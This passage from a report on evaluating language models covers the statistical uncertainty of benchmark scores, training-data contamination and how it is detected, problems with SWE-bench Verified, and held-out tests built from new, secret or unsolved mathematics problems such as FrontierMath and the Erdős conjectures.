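or about 14 points, which gives an interval from 66% to 94%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this formula makes intervals too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model solves all 30 problems, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if there were no uncertainty. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. On a 30-problem test, the Wilson interval runs from about 63% to 91% for 24 correct answers and from about 89% to 100% for a perfect score.

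A difference between two scores is less certain than either score. If two models score near 70% on separate sets of 500 items, their scores must differ by about 5.7 points before the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. With 30 problems each and scores near 80%, the gap must be about 20 points, or six problems. A rise from 80% to 87% on such a test is only two more correct answers, too few to meet that threshold.

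Comparing models item by item can detect smaller gains. Suppose models A and B both answer the same 500 items, and A gets 350 right and B gets 365, a gain of 3 points. Items that both got right or both got wrong say nothing about which is better. If b is the number of items that only B solved and a the number that only A solved, the standard error of the difference is

√(((a + b)/n − ((b − a)/n)²) / n)

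On a 500-item test, model B scores 3 points higher than model A. If B solved 25 items that A missed, and A solved 10 that B missed, the 95% interval for the gain is 3 points plus or minus 2.3, which excludes zero. If those counts are 70 and 55, the interval is 3 points plus or minus 4.4, and the gain could be luck. The two scores are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell which case they are looking at unless testers publish the results for each item.

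Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that real comparisons with one answer per item are usually closer to the second case. Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the models, which may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Averaging over many attempts removes this part. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, a typical comparison can detect a difference of 11 points if testers use neither method, 8 points if they use one and 2 to 4 points if they use both. Repeating the test doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of items, so an error bar based only on the variation between runs is too small.

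Related items provide less information than the same number of independent items. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. It also calculated that, under plausible assumptions, a test needs about 1,000 independent items to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 3 points.

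Only 16% of the articles in Bean's review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, readers have to work out for themselves whether a small gain could be luck. A confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for wrong answer keys, unequal access to tools or a grader that accepts empty responses.

### Rating the benchmarks

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, rated 158 benchmarks using published results for 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Their index is a weighted sum of three measures, each between 0 and 1:

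BHI = 0.326 D + 0.357 H + 0.316 A

D (discrimination) is higher when more pairs of models have clearly different scores and when scores are more spread out. H (headroom) is higher when capable models still score well below the maximum and scores are not rising fast. A (adoption) is higher when developers of more capable models report results on the benchmark. The weights are calculated from the data, and a measure gets more weight if it varies widely between benchmarks and overlaps little with the other measures. Humanity's Last Exam ranked first with 0.68, and GSM8K ranked 140th with 0.22.

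The index can help testers find benchmarks that still separate the best models, but none of its three measures checks whether the answer key is right. Errors in the key can even improve a benchmark's rating, because they lower strong models' scores and so increase the apparent headroom. Ansari's team checked the 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt and found that 86 were faulty.

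## Contamination of tests by training data

Even a well-made test can give a misleading score if its questions appeared in the model's training data. Contamination is a model's exposure during training to a benchmark's items, their answers, or close copies of either. It often happens by accident, because developers train models on large parts of the internet, where many benchmarks are published. Exposure doesn't always change a score, because the model may learn nothing from an item or may have been able to solve it anyway.

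### Forms of contamination

The clearest case is a word-for-word copy of a test item in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found such copies in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. The reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

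Reworked copies of test items are harder to find than exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, whatever the wording. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining text, then had a language model judge whether the closest matches were duplicates. Every item in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 76% of the contest problems from CodeForces. Not all of these duplicates are suspicious, because people learning to program also meet similar exercises. For example, one MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the matching training example is another function that does the same thing.

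*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that even if developers delete every test question from the training data, they may still leave fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic text that point to the right answer.

Test questions can also leak into training after pretraining. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, added half the questions from six benchmarks to the later training of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they included the questions and worked solutions in fine-tuning, where a model trains on example answers, the average score was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after fine-tuning on clean data. Adding the questions to a short round of reinforcement learning, which only rewarded the model's own correct answers without providing solutions, made no significant difference.

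A developer can fit a model to a benchmark without training on any of its items. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes how information leaks through the scores when someone tests on the same items repeatedly. If a developer keeps whichever version scores best, its score may partly reflect luck on those items. This also inflates the score, though it isn't contamination as defined above.

### Training on the kind of task

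*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies developers who use knowledge of a test, but not its items, when they train a model. For example, some add question-and-answer text to pretraining, and others choose the mixture of training text that gives better benchmark results.

They tested 56 pretrained models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and fitted this formula:

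A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining computation, c is the point on the logarithmic scale where models begin to beat guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same multiple-choice or mathematics data, none of it from the tests, and the lead fell to half a point on both.

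Much of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from the multiple-choice format. When the researchers stopped listing the options and instead checked which answer text a model assigned the highest probability, the newer models led by only 0.8 points. They were better at choosing among listed options but did not clearly have more knowledge.

Deliberately training a model on the test items and then reporting its score as ability is cheating, but practice with the test's format is closer to preparation. A model that knows a fact but can't handle multiple-choice questions will score near chance, so practice makes its score a better measure of its knowledge. Comparing it with a model that had no practice is unfair, though. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude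 training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers likewise recommend giving every model the same practice before a test, though this works only for models that testers can fine-tune.

Training on many mathematics problems from independent sources is real learning. If GSM8K is meant to measure skill at word problems, a model that improved by practising word problems has more of that skill. But practice complicates a different claim, that newer models get more out of the same pretraining computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that equal practice reduced the apparent progress on that measure about sixfold. The models they studied date from 2024 or earlier. Reinforcement learning has since added much more practice of this kind, so comparisons between old and new models now mix gains from practice with gains in pretraining efficiency even more.

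Practice problems written to resemble a particular benchmark are the hardest case to judge. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, including the half with no copies in the training data, but stayed near 28% on a related test, True Detective. They call this shallow generalization, although the flat result is weak evidence because the model barely beat guessing on True Detective before the fine-tuning. When they repeated the experiment with MBPP, a set of coding problems, accuracy on HumanEval, a different set, rose from 55% to 67%. Practice on near-copies can therefore teach a narrow skill or a broader one, and testers need a second benchmark to tell which. A developer who describes a narrow gain as an improvement in "reasoning" misleads people even if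 no test item leaked.

### Detection methods

One way to detect contamination is to split each test item into overlapping runs of words and search the training data for the same runs. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and looked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Such searches catch verbatim copies but miss most others. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied published filters to the semantic duplicates they had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5%. All the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

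Some developers now also check for similar meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items using exact matching, near-duplicate search and an assessment of meaning. The comparison leaves out the reference answers, so it isn't designed to catch a training task that reveals only the solution to a test item.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's training data, so they search the web for test questions instead. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) entered the first 150 characters of each sampled MMLU question into a search engine. They flagged a question if the top five results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. A flag shows that the question was available online, but not that a particular model trained on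 it.

A canary string is a unique random string that a benchmark's designer puts in every file. Developers can delete any document that contains the string from their training data, and testers can ask a finished model to complete it. A model that succeeds has almost certainly trained on a document containing the string, though perhaps not on the test items. The method misses copies that people posted without the string, and the filtering works only if developers do it.

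To check whether a model was trained on a test item, testers show it part of the item and ask for the rest. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asked for its exact words, which a model can rarely work out from the question. They also hid single words in the questions, but a model can often guess these from context, so success is weaker evidence. Completion tests miss models that learned from an item but can't recite it.

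*Preferring the published order.* Many benchmarks list their items in an arbitrary order. A model that never saw the file should find the published order no more probable than a shuffled one. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, credits Yonatan Oren and colleagues with a test of this kind whose rate of false alarms is known exactly. In a simple version, testers calculate the probability that the model gives to the whole list in its published order and in m random orders. If k of the shuffled lists are at least as probable as the original, then

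p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If a model assigns a higher probability to a test's items in their original order than in any of 99 random shuffles, the p-value is 0.01. Testers need access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. The method also misses items that the model saw separately or in a different order, and a positive result doesn't identify which items leaked.

### Detection in reasoning models

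Other detectors use the model's confidence, because a model tends to give higher probabilities to text it has trained on. Wang and colleagues tested ten detectors, including several of this kind, on models they had contaminated themselves. They measured how often a detector rated a question the model had seen as more suspicious than one it had not, so guessing would score 50%.

After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on contaminated data, three confidence-based contamination detectors averaged 73%. They then gave the model a short round of reinforcement learning on clean problems, and the detectors' scores fell to between 52% and 61%. Contamination still raised the model's own scores, which averaged 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model trained on clean data throughout. Wang and colleagues traced the drop in detection to a feature shared by many reinforcement learning algorithms, so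 a developer could hide contamination unintentionally.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with written-out reasoning. One model's average score rose from 48% to 60%, while almost all the detectors stayed near 50%. The models had also become more confident on unseen questions from the same benchmarks, which left little difference to detect. These models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, but larger reasoning models go through the same stages of training. A negative result from such a detector is therefore poor evidence that a reasoning model is uncontaminated.

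### How much exposure changes a score

Even a perfect detector would show only that exposure happened. Singh measured its effect in a controlled experiment with 2,048 small invented programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. In each task, the model chooses one of four values, and a made-up private registry determines which is correct. Nobody can work out the answer from the task, so a model that hasn't seen it should score 25%.

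For each model and language, Singh fine-tuned one copy on the answers to half the tasks and another copy on the answers to the other half, so every task had one copy that had seen its answer and one that had not. The effect of exposure is the difference in accuracy between the exposed and unexposed copies, averaged over all tasks. Because every task appears in both conditions, the difference can't be due to leaked tasks being easier.

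| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Effect in points (95% interval) | Effect after renaming fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 25% | 28% | 3.22 (2.78 to 3.66) | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 25% | 32% | 7.20 (5.71 to 8.68) | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25% | 36% | 10.66 (9.85 to 11.47) | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25% | 29% | 4.26 (2.97 to 5.56) | 4.51 |

The effect persisted after the tasks were reworded and, in the last column, the data fields were given new names. It also varied more than threefold, so testers can't correct scores by subtracting a fixed amount. The training data contained each answer 64 times, yet the exposed copies were wrong on most tasks.

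The experiment doesn't show how much contamination inflates real benchmarks. Singh used deliberate fine-tuning, whereas most accidental leaks are scattered through pretraining text. Real items are also usually solvable, and a leaked answer doesn't raise the score on an item the model would have answered correctly anyway.

### Base models that recite tests

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for contamination in base models, which have had little or no training after pretraining. Researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR gave four of them a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. A base model will often continue with more questions in the same style, but some of these models wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced several HumanEval problems in their published order, including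 the misspelling "examble".

The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the complete question, any options and the reference answer all matched. They then recalculated each model's score with every leaked item marked wrong.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval items leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K items leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
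| OpenBookQA items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GPQA items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score, 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from first to last among the four models. Its lower score is a lower bound on its ability, because it could probably have solved many of the leaked items without having trained on them. Its HumanEval score, for example, dropped from 100% to under 4%, which is surely too low for a current model on short coding exercises. Its true average lies between 68.6 and 85.2, so it may still be the best of the four. Only three of the 20 benchmarks (HellaSwag, PIQA and MATH-500) showed no leaks in any model, and even on those, a model may have trained on items it did not reproduce.

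The study also repeated an experiment by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output while solving the task included requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro for its instructions on a task about harmonising a chorale, its answer included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Usual vocal ranges are textbook knowledge, so this match could be a good guess, but guessing explains the difference between the two versions less well.

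The evidence that contamination is accelerating is weaker than the evidence that it exists. The study measured four base models from four developers at about the same time and did not test earlier versions. Only the Kimi comparison follows one developer's models over time, and it has two data points.

### SWE-bench Verified

For much of 2024 and 2025, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI coding. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and must change the code. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and removed unfair ones.

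On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Engineers had examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required details missing from the task description, such as the name of a new function, or that checked for extra features.

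These faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tasks are close to impossible, a model with no memory of the original fixes could hardly score above 84%.

The fixes are public, and models had learned some of them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an edit_only parameter, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the Django software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task description and its fix from the task's ID alone.

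OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements in models' real-world software development abilities." The examples prove that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recall or how many points recall added to its score. The 31 suspicious successes, some of which may have been good guesses, amount to about 6 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mentions a possible competitive motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better than they are.

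As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, in which its probes had found fewer and milder leaks. Scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had overly lenient tests, but a model could pass others only by guessing or remembering an unstated requirement.

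### Effects on a trend

Suppose a model's score is its true ability plus some inflation from contamination. The slope of the score over time is then the slope of ability plus the slope of inflation. If contamination adds 8 points to every model's score, every score is too high but the trend is still correct. If it adds 2 points for the first model, 6 for the next and 10 for the one after, scores rise by 4 points per model even if ability stays the same.

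Inflation is unlikely to stay constant even when the number of leaked items does, because better models need the leaked answers less. If a model recalls a share q of the answers and solves the remaining items at its true rate p, then

S = q + (1 − q)p

Suppose a model recalls the answers to a fraction q of a test's questions and answers a fraction p of the rest correctly. If q stays at 0.2 while p rises from 50% to 70%, the score rises from 60% to 76%, so constant leakage makes progress look slightly smaller than it is. If p stays at 50% while q grows from 0 to 0.4, the score rises from 50% to 70%, and the whole gain comes from recall.

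The value of q may grow, because copies and discussions of a benchmark accumulate as it ages and developers train on more text each year. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that this growth explains part of the recent gains on reasoning benchmarks, but they did not measure contamination over time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to leak than hard ones, and Spiesberger and colleagues found more semantic duplicates for the easier CodeForces problems. This pattern would limit how much leaks inflate strong models' scores, since those models solve easy items anyway. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated leading models' scores on the 2025 AIME.

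One contaminated model can distort a capability trend even if the others are clean, because the trend uses only the best score at each date. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, for example, would have set the record among the four base models above. Testers can check whether score inflation is growing by giving the same series of models both public items and secret ones of similar difficulty. The evaluation organisation METR has made this comparison with its own tasks. If scores rise faster on the public items, the difference between the slopes is an estimate of how fast the inflation is growing.

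## Held-out tests with new, secret or unsolved problems

A high score on a public test can come from ability, recall or both. If a model recalls a share q of the answers and solves the rest at its true rate p, its score is S = q + (1 − q)p. Testers see only S, and many combinations of q and p give the same S. A held-out test uses items that the developers could not have seen and the training data could not have contained, so q is zero and the score directly estimates p.

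Testers can hold out three kinds of problems: *new problems* written after the model's training data ends, *secret problems* that they never publish, and *unsolved problems* that have no known answer to leak.

### New problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested models on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modeled on GSM8K, the 2021 set of grade-school word problems. For each new problem, human writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote one that needed a similar number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded it if their answer differed from the writer's.

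Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse on GSM1k, whatever its size, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test items tended to drop more, which suggests that they had memorised some of the items. Models whose scores dropped could still solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower on GSM1k but got more than half of it right.

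The leading models may have had small gaps because their developers filtered the training data better, or because the models could solve the problems without leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, since Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. The gap between a leaked test and a fresh one of equal difficulty is q(1 − p), where q is the share of answers the model recalls and p is its score on the fresh test. If a model recalls a fifth of the answers, the gap is 10 points when p is 50% but only 1 point when p is 95%. A small gap therefore shows that a strong model's old score was about right, but its training data may still have contained leaked answers.

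GSM1k no longer serves as a held-out test. The team promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest, because they expected school mathematics to be too easy by then to tell new models apart.

Some benchmarks keep adding new problems instead. LiveBench takes new problems every month from recent programming contests, mathematics and reasoning challenges, and LiveCodeBench continually adds problems from programming contests, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026). Hudson measured the spread of scores among the ten best recent models on several coding benchmarks between 2022 and June 2026. The spread shrank early on HumanEval and MBPP, whose problems never change, but LiveCodeBench still separated the best models in 2026. The newer problems were therefore still hard enough to distinguish these models, but this result doesn't rule out that some models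 had seen them before.

*MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven mathematics competitions held for people in 2025. Such competitions produce new problems every year. It found substantial progress and confirmed that contamination had affected older benchmarks. The competitions average about 23 problems each, so a score of 80% on one of them has a margin of error of about 16 points, compared with about 6 points across all 162 problems. The problems don't stay new for long. Hudson reports that leading models scored between 60% and 95% on the 2025 AIME, but a model trained in 2026 could have seen those problems online.

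### Correcting for difficulty

A lower score on new problems may only mean that the new problems are harder. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models had already been exposed to the older flaws, so it built another version from flaws of the previous three months. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the scores:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
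|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 39.0% | 11.5% |

Both models scored more than 60 points lower on the new version. We can't tell from these scores how much of the drop came from memory and how much from harder tasks. The scores are better evidence that Astra is the stronger model, because both models were tested on the same new tasks and Astra led by 27.5 points. That comparison is fair as long as neither model's training data included the new flaws.

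Test makers can match the difficulty of new problems to old ones in advance and check the match on people. The GSM1k team showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from the new GSM1k, and paid them for finding the odd one out. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. The new problems were therefore no harder for people, and perhaps slightly easier.

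Testers can also use a reference model that is too old to have seen either set. If M is the model they want to check and R is the reference, a rough estimate of the inflation is

(old score of M − new score of M) − (old score of R − new score of R)

For example, if M drops from 80% to 65% and R drops from 50% to 40%, the estimate is 15 − 10 = 5 points. The estimate is rough because the same increase in difficulty can lower a strong model's score and a weak model's score by different amounts. A reference model that fails nearly everything is no use, because its score can't fall much even if the new set is far harder. The GSM1k team found little difference between scores on the two sets for GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which predate GSM8K.

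A benchmark that adds problems every month needs this correction repeatedly. If the March problems are easier than the February ones, a model released in March will appear to have improved. Testers can avoid this by running some older models on each new batch.

### Secret problems and FrontierMath

Secret problems can stay useful for longer than new ones. FrontierMath, run by Epoch AI, consists of original problems that mathematicians wrote and checked. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run Python code and must submit a short program that returns the answer, so grading can be automatic. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current version has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 harder ones in Tier 4. Twelve of the 338 are public examples, and Epoch AI normally reports scores on the others.

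OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 problems, and has access to all of them and to all the solutions except those for a held-out set of 50. Epoch AI needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about these arrangements. In a statement that appears in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the material. Most of FrontierMath is therefore held out from OpenAI's own models only if OpenAI keeps that agreement.

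Held-out problems can be used to check whether a developer's access to the other problems raised its model's score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved eight of the 48 in at least one of two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. It thus solved 25% of the unseen problems and 11% of the others, whereas a leak would have raised its score on the others. The standard error of the difference is about 11 points, so this is evidence against a large advantage from access but not against a small one.

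Results from another developer are more convincing because Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned problems with other parties. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4 in June 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4. Tier 4 has about 40 problems, so that score means one failure and a lead of four problems over Fable 5.

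GPT-5 Pro's scores of 13% in each run are not directly comparable with these, because Epoch AI has since corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original benchmark. All models scored higher after the corrections, though their ranking stayed similar. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% to be cautious. Secrecy may have let the errors go unnoticed for longer, because outsiders can't report mistakes in problems they never see.

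### Repeated testing and who should hold the problems

When testers run a model on its developer's computers, they send the developer their secret problems. The GSM1k team did this believing that companies don't usually train on such data. As a precaution, they withheld a few finished problems from every model. If a later model did much better on the problems they had sent than on the withheld ones, a leak would be a likely reason.

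*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes how Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's computers to protect FrontierMath. Testers can do this only with models whose parameters are public. The other company's service produced so many errors that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1 to 3 instead of all 290, which made the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

Secrecy doesn't prevent the inflation that comes from keeping whichever version scores best. Suppose a developer submits ten versions of a model, each with a 50% chance of solving any given problem, and announces only the best result. The best of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

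1.54 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 41) = 0.12

The announced score would be about 12 points too high on a test with 41 problems and 4.5 points too high on one with 290. The holder of a secret set can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions, publishing all the scores or testing the chosen version on problems not used to choose it.

A developer is poorly placed to keep a secret test for its own models because it also decides what they train on. Independent organisations need money, but much of it comes from developers. For example, xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4, although Epoch AI kept the right to publish any result. It is less of a problem for a developer to pay for an evaluation than to own the questions. Ideally, the test would be held by an organisation that trains no models, owns the problems, discloses who has seen which of them and reports scores on the unseen ones separately. It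 should also let a few outside experts check the answer key.

### Unsolved problems

The fast Fourier transform is a widely used method for breaking a signal into frequencies. It takes about N log N operations for N samples, and for decades nobody knew whether the logarithm was necessary. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that, in the standard theoretical model, the minimum is about N√(log N). *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that the proof first shows that every method in this model needs at least a constant times N√(log N) operations, and then that there are methods whose exponent on the logarithm is as close to 1/2 as desired.

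Both halves have computer-checked proofs in Lean. Within a day, an outside blogger rebuilt them and found no unfinished steps or added assumptions. The checker also rejected a version of the theorem that the blogger had deliberately altered. Maier compared the formal statements with those in the paper and found that they match.

The model could not have memorised this proof, because no proof existed yet, but it could have drawn on published techniques, as human mathematicians do. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that even a famous problem may turn out to need only a small change to a known method, and that experts may take a long time to decide how much of a solution is new.

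A solution to an open problem can also draw on other people's unpublished ideas. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denies this.

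### Successes without a rate

When an AI system solves an open problem, the result proves that the system could solve it under some conditions, but doesn't show how often it would succeed on similar problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an "existence proof". On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The success rate is therefore unknown, since OpenAI could have tried ten problems or a thousand.

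On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers in 372 groups. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, which implies a success rate of about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 groups as full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6%. Counting only the 42% with complete Lean proofs gives 4%. All three rates depend on the problems OpenAI chose, and easier problems would give higher rates.

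The human contribution varies just as much. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI said it gave one prompt to one agent for most of the October results. Leech and colleagues found that the company had published the prompts for only ten of them. For First Proof, an earlier set of research problems, people picked some of OpenAI's solutions as the best of a few attempts.

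Even careful record keepers have trouble deciding what counts as a solution by AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems lists three such decisions within five weeks. On 11 August 2026, Epoch AI credited humans with a result in group theory because one of its authors said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. The next day, it provisionally credited AI with a result by three people and Claude. In September, it introduced the label "human + AI" for cases where AI was essential but did not work alone. Changes in these rules could raise or lower a count of AI solutions even if the models stayed the same. The page stopped showing failed AI attempts in June.

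### A fixed list of unsolved problems

To measure a success rate, testers must choose the problems in advance and report every attempt. For the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, all posed or popularised by Paul Erdős. He chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. Each model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, working alone and without internet access, and has one attempt with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

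With so few successes, the 95% Wilson interval for Astra's rate runs from about 1% to 10%. For a model that solved none, it runs from 0% to about 5%, so the main run alone doesn't prove that Astra is better. Further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, help with this question:

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
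| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so its two successes in the main run were probably not luck. The other four models failed on both, though they had only one attempt at each. All of Astra's attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main run. Reporting only the five solutions would leave out Astra's failures on the other 63 problems, most of which it failed several times.

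By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The solutions may end up in the training data of later models. Epoch AI suggests removing problems solved before a new model's training data ends, then comparing all models on the rest. This prevents models from recalling the solutions but biases the comparison against older models. If testers remove the five problems that Astra solved, its score on the rest must be zero, and any newer model that solves one will look like an improvement.

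### From held-out problems to other tasks

A model's score on one held-out test may reveal little about its score on another. Astra solved 98% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems and 3% of the Erdős conjectures. The Tier 4 problems have known answers that a program can check, while mathematicians had failed to solve the conjectures, which require a complete formal proof. Writing such a proof can be a large task in itself. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page AI proof about distances between points that grew to 1.2 million lines in Lean. The 3% may therefore understate Astra's mathematical ability.

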